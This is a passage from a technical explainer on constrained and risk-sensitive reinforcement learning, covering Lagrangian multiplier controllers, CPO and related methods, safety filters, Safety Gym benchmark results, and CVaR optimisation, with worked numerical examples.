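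These were the best results on Safety Gym in 2020. They mainly concern violations during training, which matter most when training on a real machine. The team set the gains by hand.

### When the multiplier gets stuck high

A cost usually can't go below zero, so the multiplier can rise much faster than it can fall. With a limit of 25 and η = 0.035, one update can lower λ by at most 0.875, but a cost of 200 raises it by more than 6.

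Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, describe an extreme case in which the agent must stay safe with a probability of at least 99.9%. If an early policy is safe only half the time for ten updates, the running total reaches about 5. A perfectly safe policy exceeds the requirement by only 0.001, so the total then needs almost 5,000 updates to return to zero, and the agent is far too cautious in the meantime.

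Their remedy, borrowed from control engineering, is to leave the worst violations out of the running total. In their car-following simulation, they left out any shortfall above 0.2, counted those between 0.05 and 0.2 at 30%, and counted smaller ones in full. The proportional term still responded to all of them. The change fixed a problem that arose when training started from five deliberately unsafe policies. Without the change, the total hardly fell, so training produced policies that were completely safe but earned little reward.

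The same simulation shows why a controller needs both proportional and integral terms. The car had to follow another closely while staying at least two metres behind it, with a probability of 90% in one test and 99.9% in the other. Purely proportional penalties with weights of 12 and 80 both missed the required probability, and the larger one also oscillated. A purely integral multiplier roughly met the requirement but oscillated in the 90% test. The combined method met both requirements without periodic oscillation and earned the most reward of the methods that were safe enough.

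### Augmented Lagrangians

Augmented Lagrangians, which go back to work by Hestenes and Powell in 1969, change the objective that the policy maximises. For one constraint the new objective is

J(π) − [max(0, λ + ρ(C(π) − d))² − λ²]/(2ρ),

where ρ sets the strength of a quadratic penalty. Differentiating it shows that the weight on the cost is max(0, λ + ρ(C(π) − d)). At the start of a policy step this equals the multiplier plus a proportional term with gain ρ. The difference is that the weight is part of the objective, so it falls as the policy's cost falls, even within the step. In the classical method, λ then takes on the value of this weight, so ρ also replaces the step size η.

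The quadratic term can make the correct solution an optimum of the augmented objective. In the cosine problem, the best multiplier made π/6 the worst point in the interval. With the same multiplier and ρ = 5, the augmented objective has its best value at π/6. With ρ = 2, π/6 is only a local optimum, and π/2 has a better value.

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied this to diffusion policies. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action in a series of small refinements, so it can represent several very different good actions, unlike the bell-curve policies that most methods use. The algorithm uses the slope of the Lagrangian to guide these refinements. With the plain Lagrangian, the landscape was rugged, the multiplier was unstable and the agent repeatedly violated its limit. With the quadratic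 term, the multiplier settled and the agent reached its limit sooner. The full method met the limits on all the tasks tested, from Safety Gym and a set of simulated robots with speed limits.

The team also added the quadratic term to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, but found no consistent improvement. They attribute this to SAC's bell-curve policy. Their own method also averages several cost critics, so its gain over other methods can't be credited to the quadratic term alone, but the comparison between the two diffusion versions is direct evidence that the term helps.

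### A controller with a moving target

Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which the control theorist Han introduced in 1998, estimates the disturbances acting on a system and cancels them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to set the multiplier λ in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. They model the cost C as obeying C″ = f − λ, where f combines noise, policy changes and everything else that affects the cost. (The paper has a plus sign before λ, but its update rule requires a minus.) A component called an observer estimates f from the measured costs, at a speed set by its gain ω.

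The controller's target r starts at the current cost and moves smoothly toward the limit d at a speed set by c. If the cost starts at 60 and is steady, and the limit is 25, then r = 25 + 35(1 + ct)e^(−ct). With c = 0.1 and time counted in updates, the target is about 51 after ten updates and 26 after fifty. The multiplier therefore responds gently at first instead of reacting to the full violation at once.

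After substituting the observer's estimate, the update becomes

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂)(C − r) + (k₂ + ω)(C′ − r′) + ωk₁ ∫(C − r) dt − r″.

The first three terms are proportional, derivative and integral terms in the gap between the cost and its target. For a fixed ω, the algorithm is therefore a PID controller with a moving target and a small correction for the target's acceleration. The other novelty is that the algorithm adjusts ω during training, based on how abruptly the cost has been changing. The paper proves that its estimate of f has a smaller error than that of an integral controller, which is the plain update, but the proof does not compare it with PID.

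The experiments compare all three with four reinforcement learning algorithms on two simulated tasks. The table gives the percentage of training in which the agent violated its limit.

| Algorithm | Task | Plain | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | CarPush | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| PPO | RacecarGoal | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| TRPO | CarPush | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| TRPO | RacecarGoal | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| DDPG | CarPush | 66 | 52 | 47 |
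| DDPG | RacecarGoal | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| TD3 | CarPush | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| TD3 | RacecarGoal | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC has the lowest rate in every row, but its improvement over PID ranges from large to negligible. The abstract's claims of 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower costs are best cases. Runs also varied a lot, and for PPO on RacecarGoal the spread was more than 20 points for both PID and ADRC, nearly as large as the difference between them.

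The team also tested the controller with parts removed, using PPO on RacecarGoal. The violation rate was 33% for the full controller, 65% without the moving target, and 54% without what appears to be the automatic adjustment of ω, so both parts seem to contribute. PID's rate in the same test was 79%. Among fully trained PPO policies on a simulated swimmer, ADRC had a violation rate of 14%, compared with 28% for PID, and almost the same reward.

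### A multiplier for every state

All these methods use one multiplier for a limit on the average cost. If a limit has to hold from every starting state, each state needs its own multiplier, and a continuous space has infinitely many states. Feasible Actor-Critic, a method from 2021, therefore trains a network to output the multiplier for a given state. The delivery robot could then face a heavy penalty near the wet doorway and none in a dry corridor.

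The plain update works poorly for such a network. It changes the network's weights, which all states share, so a violation at the doorway can also raise the multiplier in the corridor next to it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, published a remedy in May 2026. For each state x in a sample, their algorithm first computes the multiplier that an augmented Lagrangian would assign,

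max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

where F(x) is the expected discounted number of unsafe steps from x onward. It then trains the network to output these values by minimising the squared error. The policy's objective includes the quadratic penalty, and ρ grows by 1% at a time, up to a maximum, while violations remain too large. The timescales are separate here too, with one round of multiplier updates for every 200 policy updates.

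They combined this with SAC and tested it on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds each. Requiring F(x) ≤ 0 made policies too cautious, so they relaxed the limit to 0.1. Their method had the best overall balance of return and cost, while SAC with a single plain multiplier and SAC with a plainly updated network both oscillated strongly. A PID controller and an earlier augmented Lagrangian reduced the oscillation somewhat but often lowered return. When the team kept the quadratic penalty but went back to the plain update of the network, the oscillation got worse, which suggests that the regression step matters in its own right. The success with SAC also casts doubt on the idea that bell-curve policies prevent the quadratic term from working, although the two sets of experiments differ in other ways.

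The paper proves that the multipliers converge and that the limiting policy is optimal, but the proof assumes that the return is concave and F is convex as functions of the policy. Reinforcement learning problems generally do not satisfy these assumptions. The trained network also gives some idea of where the danger is. In a task with obstacles, the multipliers around the obstacles rose as the robot's speed increased, because it needed more distance to brake. The multipliers inside the obstacles fell, because a faster robot gets out sooner.

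## How can a constraint be imposed without a Lagrange multiplier?

A Lagrangian method may violate the limit many times before its multiplier grows large enough to enforce it. Other methods recalculate at each update how much reward to give up to meet the limit, change the objective so that it needs no multiplier, or check each action before the agent takes it.

The best-known method is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented it as the first general algorithm for neural network policies that nearly satisfies its constraints at every update. CPO extends Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which seeks the largest improvement in return without changing the policy by more than a set amount δ. TRPO measures this change by the average KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities. The policies within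 δ of the current one form the trust region.

### One CPO update

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes. Estimate its cost J_C, the slope g of the return and the slope b of the cost with respect to the network's parameters.
2. Treat return and cost as straight lines near the current policy. A change x in the parameters then changes the return by gᵀx and the cost by bᵀx. The KL divergence is roughly ½xᵀHx, where the matrix H describes how sensitive the action probabilities are to the parameters.
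3. Find the x that maximises gᵀx subject to J_C + bᵀx ≤ d and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.
4. If no x meets both conditions, take a recovery step instead. This is the step within the trust region that lowers the predicted cost most, whatever it does to the return.
5. Check the proposed step against the batch, and shorten it until the estimated cost and the change in policy are acceptable.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and the trust region is a circle of radius 1. The return rises by 1 for each unit of either parameter, and the cost rises by 10 for each unit of the first. The measured cost is 22 and the limit is 25. Without the limit, the best step is (0.71, 0.71), which adds 1.41 to the return but raises the predicted cost to 29. CPO instead takes the step (0.30, 0.95), which adds 1.25 to the return and raises the predicted cost to 25. If the measured cost were 40, no step in the circle could bring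 it below 30, so CPO would take the recovery step (−1, 0), which would lower the return by 1.

Step 3 does produce a multiplier, about 0.07 in the first case. But CPO computes it from the current batch and then discards it, so no running total can overshoot.

### What the bound promises

Achiam and colleagues proved that if the new policy solves the trust region problem exactly, its cost satisfies

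J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. It measures how much those actions can change the expected cost in the worst state. The experiments used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, which makes the extra term about 5,600ε. Even if ε is 0.01, the bound allows a cost 56 above the limit, and the limits in the experiments were between 0.1 and 10. The bound is a worst case and real violations were far smaller, but it's too loose to certify that a policy's cost stays close to the limit.

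"Constrained Policy Optimization" also derives an update that, in theory, never breaks the limit if training starts from a feasible policy. The update penalises every change to the policy, and when γ is close to 1 the penalty is so steep that the steps might be very small. The CPO algorithm uses the trust region to allow larger steps.

Even the loose bound doesn't cover CPO as implemented. The algorithm solves a linear approximation of the problem, with slopes estimated from a finite batch, and it only approximates the products with H⁻¹ because H is too large to invert. To compensate, a small network predicts the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps, and CPO adds this prediction to the cost as a safety margin. In tests, the margin made up for almost all of the approximation error, though CPO came close to meeting the limits without it.

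### CPO against fixed penalties

The 2017 experiments used simulated robots. In the Circle task, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves a strip narrower than the circle. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every environment. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. On Ant-Circle, which uses a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian method's cost spiked around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run, because the multiplier had not yet adjusted to the new behaviour.

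On the same task, the team trained agents with fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the agents pursued reward and accumulated massive costs. With a weight of 5, they avoided the cost and never learned to earn any reward. The team tested only these three weights, and an engineer would next have tried 2 or 3. The result shows how narrow the range of good weights can be, but it doesn't show that every fixed weight fails.

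CPO also leaves some numbers in the reward for the designer to choose. In *No More Hand-Tuning Rewards*, Van Havermaet, Khaluf and Simoens (2021) describe a grid where the agent loses 1 point per move and some tiles can destroy it. The limit allows destruction in up to 90% of episodes. With no penalty for destruction, the best policy takes a path that destroys the agent 87.5% of the time, because ending early saves moves. With a penalty of 100 points, the agent makes a long detour with no risk. A penalty of 10 gives the path the designer wants, which has a 10% risk. They conclude that the designer has to know the right policy in advance to choose the penalty, and their own algorithm leaves the penalty out of the objective. In their example, though, any penalty between about 1 and 42 gives the intended path, and a limit of 20% would have ruled out the path with the 87.5% risk.

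### Safety Gym reverses the result

Two years after CPO, its first author, Achiam, tested it on harder tasks with Ray and Amodei. Their paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Safety Gym, whose 18 constrained environments combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. The robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route. Each unsafe step counts as 1, and the limit in the experiments was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

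The results are scaled so that unconstrained PPO has a return and violation of 1. CPO's average violation was 0.593, compared with 0.026 for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and 0.018 for TRPO with one. CPO's return was higher (0.784, compared with 0.24 and 0.331), but it earned much of that return by breaking the limit. On the four-legged robot, CPO violated the limit about as much as unconstrained PPO did, while the Lagrangian methods earned almost no return.

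Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's failure to approximation errors and noted that the failure contradicts the 2017 result. They had left out the safety margin, which may account for some of the difference. They also tuned the methods by hand and ran only three seeds per environment, but the gap in violations is too large for chance alone to explain.

### Other ways to change the update

Projection methods first take a step to increase reward, then correct it to meet the constraint. Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO, 2020) takes the full TRPO step and then moves to the nearest point where the predicted cost meets the limit. In the two-parameter example, it would move to (0.71, 0.71) and then back to (0.30, 0.71). This adds 1.01 to the return, compared with 1.25 for CPO. The main tuning parameter is still the size of the trust region, δ, but the designer also chooses how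 to measure "nearest". The related methods FOCOPS and CUP also end with a projection, but they need only ordinary gradient steps and don't use CPO's matrix H.

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO), from 2021, improves the return while every cost is within its limit plus a tolerance, and otherwise takes a step to reduce one of the costs that are too high. The tolerance is its tuning parameter. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* that handling one constraint at a time becomes inefficient when there are many.

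A barrier method makes the objective fall steeply as the policy approaches the limit. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), from 2020, maximises

J(π) + (1/t) log(d − C(π)),

where the tuning parameter t sets how close to the limit the policy can profitably go. In the two-state world where no weight could break the tie, t = 20 makes the agent stay with probability 0.81 instead of 0.75 and earn 0.35 instead of 0.4. A larger t loses less return, but the barrier then rises more abruptly near the limit, so a noisy update can jump over it. The logarithm is undefined once the policy breaks the limit, so training has to start from a feasible policy.

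An exact penalty charges only for the part of the cost above the limit. Penalized PPO (P3O), from 2022, maximises

J(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d),

with a tuning parameter κ. This resembles a fixed penalty, but it gives the agent no reason to lower the cost any further once it meets the limit. In the two-state world with κ = 2, always leaving scores −0.2, always staying scores 0.2, and staying with probability 0.75 scores 0.4. The right policy is now the only optimum, and it remains so for any κ above 1. Unlike an ordinary weight, κ only has to be high enough, although a very high κ can make training unstable. In a convex problem, κ has to exceed the best multiplier. In the cosine problem, κ has to be more than three times that multiplier before π/6 beats π/2.

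Sauté, also from 2022, adds the remaining cost budget to the state and replaces the reward with a penalty once the agent has used up that budget. The limit then applies to each episode instead of to the average across episodes, and the tuning parameter is the size of the penalty.

### Correcting the action instead of the policy

A filter checks each action just before the agent takes it. The simplest kind predicts the cost of the next step and replaces an unsafe action with the closest one it predicts to be safe. Its tuning parameter is the margin it keeps from the cost limit. Which action counts as closest depends on how the designer represents actions as numbers, and Ray and colleagues caution that these methods can be sensitive to that choice.

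A robot moving too fast to brake needs a filter that predicts more than one step ahead. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tests two such filters, each with a fallback policy trained to keep the agent as safe as possible. One uses a network to estimate how safe the agent would remain under the fallback policy and blocks the action if the estimate is below a threshold. The other simulates the upcoming steps and allows the action only if the agent can reach a known safe state within a fixed number of steps. The tuning parameters are the threshold and the number of steps. On tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the baselines' return.

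A filter that blocks every step onto a wet tile also imposes a stricter requirement than the limit of one wet tile per episode. It would block the delivery robot's detour too, so the robot would never deliver anything. To enforce the original limit, the filter would have to count the wet tiles already crossed in the episode.

### What each method guarantees

The guarantees in the table hold only under ideal conditions, such as exact updates and a correct model.

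| Method | Tuning parameter | What stays within the limit | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | multiplier step size | average cost, at convergence | measured costs |
| Exact penalty | κ | average cost, at convergence | measured costs |
| CPO, PCPO | δ | average cost, approximately, after every update | slopes of return and cost |
| Barrier | t | average cost, after every update | a feasible starting policy |
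| Sauté | penalty for overspending | cost of each episode, at convergence | the remaining budget as part of the state |
| Filter | margin, threshold or number of steps | every step | a model or learned safety estimate, and usually a fallback policy |

Even a guarantee that holds at every update covers only the average across episodes, not each episode. A filter offers a stronger guarantee but requires more knowledge of the system. Engineers sometimes have the equations of motion, and *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) supplies them so that researchers can compare control theory with reinforcement learning. Safety-Gymnasium doesn't supply them, so the 2025 filters had to learn from experience which states are dangerous, and their safety depends on how well they learned this.

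Ray and colleagues note that a method that learns costs purely from experience, and keeps no record of past experience, has to continue having unsafe episodes to learn about them. This applies to standard CPO as much as to PPO with a multiplier.

### Later benchmarks

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added robots and tasks to Safety Gym and implemented 16 algorithms in one library. The table summarises their results on 20 navigation tasks. Each method's average return includes any tasks on which it exceeded the limit.

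| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average return (unconstrained PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 0.36 |
| CUP | 11 | 0.41 |
| PCPO | 9 | 0.40 |
| PID Lagrangian | 9 | 0.30 |
| CPO | 8 | 0.67 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 0.64 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 0.35 |

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian perform almost equally, and they are the closest comparison because both use TRPO's trust region. The large gap of 2019 has disappeared, and differences in code may partly explain why. When Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's earlier implementation of CPO on four of the navigation tasks, its cost was higher than their own version's on all four and about twice as high on three. CPO's cost also oscillated less during training than PPO-Lagrangian's. PCPO earned a lower return than CPO on 18 of the 20 tasks, as expected if its correction gives up more return than necessary. On six easier tasks with a speed limit,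 CPO and PCPO always stayed within the limit.

CPO is still a common baseline, for example in *CSPO* (2026), but recent results do not clearly favour it. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that on harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian were sometimes safer than other methods but often had negative returns, while PPO-Lagrangian often collapsed. No method came close to perfect safety. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO earned high returns, but its costs were close to or above the limit for long stretches, and the Lagrangian baselines' costs stayed above the limit. Both papers propose a competing algorithm, which reduces the incentive to tune the baselines carefully.

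*CRAX* (2026), a newer and faster benchmark, counts a method as safe on a task if its average cost is below 25. Unconstrained PPO was safe on 12% of the tasks. A PPO version of Sauté met the limit on two tasks, Reacher and Pathway, but otherwise behaved much like unconstrained PPO, even though it is designed to keep every episode within budget.

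## What does risk-sensitive reinforcement learning optimise, and how?

Constrained methods maximise the expected return, and most of them limit an expected cost. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the expected return in the objective with a risk measure and looks for the policy that maximises it.

Suppose policy A returns 10 in every episode, while policy B returns 12 in 95% of episodes and crashes in the other 5%, for a return of −20. B has the higher mean, so an ordinary algorithm would choose it. Three common risk measures can reverse that choice if the designer sets enough risk aversion.

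| Measure | Setting | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | – | 10 | 10.4 | B |
| Mean-variance | k = 0.005 | 10 | 10.16 | B |
| Mean-variance | k = 0.01 | 10 | 9.91 | A |
| Entropic | β = 0.01 | 10 | 10.13 | B |
| Entropic | β = 0.02 | 10 | 9.81 | A |
| CVaR | α = 0.9 | 10 | 10.22 | B |
| CVaR | α = 0.5 | 10 | 8.8 | A |
| CVaR | α = 0.05 | 10 | −20 | A |

### Three risk measures

The mean-variance criterion is the mean return minus k times its variance. B's variance is 48.64, so A scores higher than B once k exceeds about 0.008. However, the criterion penalises unusually high returns as well as unusually low ones. A policy C that returns 10 in 95% of episodes and 42 in the rest never does worse than A, but its variance is also 48.64, so with k = 0.05 it scores 9.2, less than A. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, add that the criterion is known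 to underestimate the risk of rare catastrophes.

The entropic risk measure of a return R is

−(1/β) log E[exp(−βR)],

where β > 0 sets the strength of the aversion. The exponential gives low returns extra weight. At β = 0.02 a crash weighs about twice as much as an equally likely success, and at β = 0.2 about 600 times as much. For small β the measure is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, but it never marks a policy down for an extra good return. The choice between A and B flips at a β of about 0.014. That number depends on the units of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the choice as multiplying β by ten.

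Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. If α is 0.05 or less, B's worst episodes are all crashes and its CVaR is −20. For a larger α, they include some successes too, and the average is

[0.05 × (−20) + (α − 0.05) × 12]/α = 12 − 1.6/α.

This equals 10 at α = 0.8, so A wins for every α below that. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

CVaR differs from the α-quantile of the return, known in finance as value at risk. At α = 0.1, B's quantile is 12, and it would still be 12 if the penalty for a crash were 2,000 points. CVaR would fall, but it does not reflect improvements above the quantile. At α = 0.5, policy C has a CVaR of 10, the same as A, because its occasional return of 42 is above the quantile.

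### Learning from the worst episodes

An ordinary policy gradient method makes the actions in high-return episodes more likely. Tamar and colleagues derived the corresponding update for CVaR.

1. Run the current policy for N episodes and sort them by return.
2. Find the return of the episode at position αN from the bottom (rounded up). This is the threshold v, an estimate of the α-quantile.
3. Discard every episode with a return above v.
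4. Give each remaining episode the weight R − v, which is zero or negative.
5. For each remaining episode, add up the gradients of the log-probabilities of its actions and multiply the sum by the episode's weight. Add these products, divide by αN, and move the policy's parameters in the resulting direction.

If policy B crashes in 5 of 100 episodes and α is 0.1, the threshold is 12. The five crashes get a weight of −32 and the other 95 episodes get zero, so the update makes the actions that led to the crashes less likely.

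The constant v subtracted from each return has to be the quantile. An ordinary policy gradient allows any constant, including zero, but here a change in the policy also changes which episodes are among the worst. If all returns were positive, an update without the subtraction would make the actions in the worst episodes more likely. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which omitting the subtraction makes the error arbitrarily large. With the subtraction, the bias of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and under smoothness assumptions the algorithm converges to a local optimum.

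They tested the method on Tetris, with scores of 1, 4, 8 and 16 for clearing one to four lines at once, so that waiting for a big clearance scored more but was riskier. They set α to 0.05 and played 1,000 games per update. Compared with an ordinary policy gradient, the CVaR version ended with a lower average score but a higher average over its worst games. The two policies differed most in how they handled deep wells, the narrow gaps between filled columns that can score highly when a piece fills them but make the stack taller. The CVaR policy avoided creating them. The method learns slowly because it discards 95% of the games.

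### Turning the tail into an ordinary average

Rockafellar and Uryasev published another formula for CVaR in 2000:

CVaR = the maximum over y of y − (1/α) E[max(0, y − R)].

The expectation is the average shortfall, the amount by which the return falls below a threshold y. For policy B at α = 0.1, the expression is −10 at y = 0, −4 at y = 12 and −76 at y = 20. Its maximum value, −4, is the CVaR and occurs at the α-quantile, y = 12.

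With y held fixed, the policy only has to minimise an average, which ordinary reinforcement learning can do. The problem therefore has two levels. The inner one finds the policy with the smallest average shortfall for a given y, and the outer one searches for the best y. But a shortfall depends on the whole episode's reward, so the agent has to know how much it has already collected. In 2011 Bäuerle and Ott solved this by adding a number b to the state, equal to y minus the reward so far. The agent earns nothing during the episode and −max(0, b) at the end. (With discounting, b is also divided by γ after each move.)

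Suppose the agent gets either 0 or 40 points from a coin flip, then chooses once between A and B. The designer wants to maximise CVaR at α = 0.6.

| Choice after 0 | Choice after 40 | CVaR at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 16.67 |
| A | B | 15.67 |
| B | A | 17 |
| B | B | 16 |

The outer search ends at y = 50. After a flip that pays 0, b is still 50. Neither policy can reach 50, so the average shortfall is 50 minus the mean, and B is better because its mean is higher. After a flip that pays 40, b is 10. A is then better because it is certain to reach 10, while B could end 30 points short. The best action therefore depends on the points already collected, even though the options are the same in both cases. A policy based only on the current options cannot carry out this plan.

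Many practical methods use such a policy anyway. In a Tetris experiment by Tamar and colleagues, the policy did not see the score and still learned sensible behaviour. Whether the loss matters depends on how much the score should change what the agent does next.

Because the risk level α appears only in the outer problem, solving the inner problem for every starting value of b gives the best policy for every risk level. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) does this in a single run by rounding b to a grid. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) also uses b when the reward comes from human feedback.

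### Plans that look wrong halfway through

If an agent receives 0 from the coin flip and then calculates the CVaR at α = 0.6 of the remaining return, A scores 10 and B scores 9.33. The agent would then prefer A, even though it had planned to choose B.

Both calculations are correct. At the start, the worst 60% of episodes include every episode that opens with 0, so B's higher mean is an advantage. They include only the worst fifth of the episodes that open with 40, which favours A. Halfway through, the agent already knows how the coin fell and applies α = 0.6 afresh to the rest of the episode. Static CVaR, which applies the measure once to the whole episode's return, is called time-inconsistent for this reason. It can also lead to behaviour that an observer would find odd, such as gambling after bad luck and playing safe after good luck.

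The alternative is to apply the measure at every step. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, write the value of an action a in a state s as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ CVaR(V(s')),

where V(s') is the value of the next state under its best action. This is the usual recursive equation of reinforcement learning with CVaR in place of the mean. Some policy that looks only at the current state is always optimal, and the agent never has a reason to abandon its plan. In the coin example it chooses A both times. Judged by static CVaR, that plan scores 16.67 instead of 17.

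Stepwise risk can be far more cautious than its α suggests. Suppose an episode has ten fair coin flips, each worth 0 or 1. At α = 0.5, static CVaR is the average of the worse half of the totals, about 3.77. Stepwise CVaR counts only the worse half of each flip's outcomes, so its value is 0, a total that occurs in one episode out of 1,024. Deng and colleagues see this caution as an advantage when the agent must never enter a catastrophic state, because static CVaR may allow that if the total reward remains acceptable. Muni and colleagues object that stepwise policies are hard to interpret and often too conservative. The example supports the first objection, because a designer who picks α = 0.5 for a long episode would struggle to say which episodes the agent is guarding against.

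The entropic measure avoids the dilemma when there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the reward already collected multiplies the expectation for every option by the same factor and cannot change which is best. Applying the measure at every step gives the same result as applying it once at the end. With discounting, a reward t steps into the episode is multiplied by γᵗ, so the agent's effective risk aversion falls over time and it needs to know how many steps have passed. More generally, *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those built by applying a static one repeatedly.

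### Critics that learn the whole distribution

A distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of the future return, for example as a list of quantiles, while an ordinary critic predicts only the mean. After each action, the algorithm forms a target by adding the reward to a discounted sample from the distribution predicted for the next state. If the target is above the current estimate of the α-quantile, the estimate moves up by an amount proportional to α. If the target is below it, the estimate moves down by an amount proportional to 1 − α. The estimate settles where a fraction α of the targets fall below it.

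From such a distribution, the agent can compute the CVaR of each action and choose the action with the highest. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes this rule, which accounts only for the return still to come. In the coin example, an agent following the rule chooses A both times and misses the best static plan. The rule does not solve the stepwise problem in general either, because the critic passes the full distribution back from each state to the previous one, whereas the stepwise equation passes back only its CVaR. According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that the resulting policies are optimal for neither objective.

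Lim and Malik's remedy was to track the reward so far and choose the action with the smallest average shortfall from the remaining threshold. A distributional critic suits this well because one predicted distribution gives the average shortfall for any threshold. In the coin example, the agent uses the same two distributions to choose B when b is 50 and A when b is 10.

### A shortcut that doesn't find the best policy

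Tracking the reward so far makes the state space much larger, because that reward can take any value. For several years researchers preferred to track the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. The idea comes from a third formula for CVaR, which defines it as the lowest mean an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by up to 1/α, while keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1. For policy B at α = 0.1, the adversary raises the chance of a crash from 5% to 50%, which gives a mean of −4, the same CVaR as before.

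In an episode with several steps, the adversary spreads this distortion over the possible next states. When it raises or lowers a state's probability, that state's risk level for the rest of the episode rises or falls accordingly. (Under stepwise risk, the adversary can instead distort the probabilities by the full factor again at every step.) Chow and colleagues turned this into a planning algorithm in 2015, and many others built on it.

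*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the algorithm can return the wrong policy however finely it divides the risk levels. In the paper's counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state it earns 10. In the other it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The worse half of episodes averages 0 if the agent takes the certain 0 and −14 if it gambles. The best possible CVaR is therefore 0, but the algorithm reports 4.

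The error arises because the algorithm lets the agent choose its action after the adversary has distorted the probabilities, whereas a policy has to be fixed beforehand. If the adversary puts all the weight on the first state, the agent responds with the gamble, whose mean is 40. The adversary does best by putting 60% of the weight there, which makes the overall value 4 whichever action the agent chooses. But if the agent has committed to the certain 0, it can't switch to the gamble, so the adversary can put all the weight on the first state and the value is 0.

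The formula still works for evaluating an ordinary fixed policy, and a similar decomposition finds the best policy for value at risk. Hau and colleagues stress that methods that track the reward accumulated so far don't have this problem. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, then proved that the value computed for a policy that tracks its risk level is never below its true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also found a decision problem where no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting risk level, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

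### Can an ordinary reward do the same?

A designer can make an ordinary algorithm choose A over B by lowering the reward for a crash. B's mean drops below 10 if a crash earns less than −28, but this threshold depends on how often B crashes. If B crashed in only 1% of episodes, the reward would have to be below −188. CVaR at α = 0.1 ranks A above B in both cases without any change to the crash reward.

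Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked whether a different reward function could build in risk aversion for every environment. Economists model risk aversion with a concave function f, which adds less for each further gain. The new reward function would have to make every trajectory's return equal f of its original return. Skalse and Abate proved that this is impossible when the discount factor is at least 0.5, because if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return must be a constant plus a positive multiple of the other. This rules out the exponential function on which the entropic measure is based, as well as logarithmic and quadratic functions.

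This is because the reward for a move is the same whatever came before it, whereas under a concave function the same move counts for less when the agent has already collected a lot of reward.

Skalse and Abate count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, and their result depends on this standard. If a reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, a suitable reward would exist for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. They defend the stricter standard because training rarely finds the optimal policy, so a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly. This is a good reason, but under that standard the theorem does not rule out finding a reward that works for one environment, as the lower crash reward does for A and B.

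The theorem also doesn't cover CVaR, which is not the average of any fixed function of the return. If the state doesn't record the result of the flip, the coin example shows that no ordinary reward can make the CVaR-optimal plan the only optimal one. That plan takes different actions in the same state, depending on the flip. An ordinary reward could make both actions optimal only if they tied, and then the other three plans would be optimal too.

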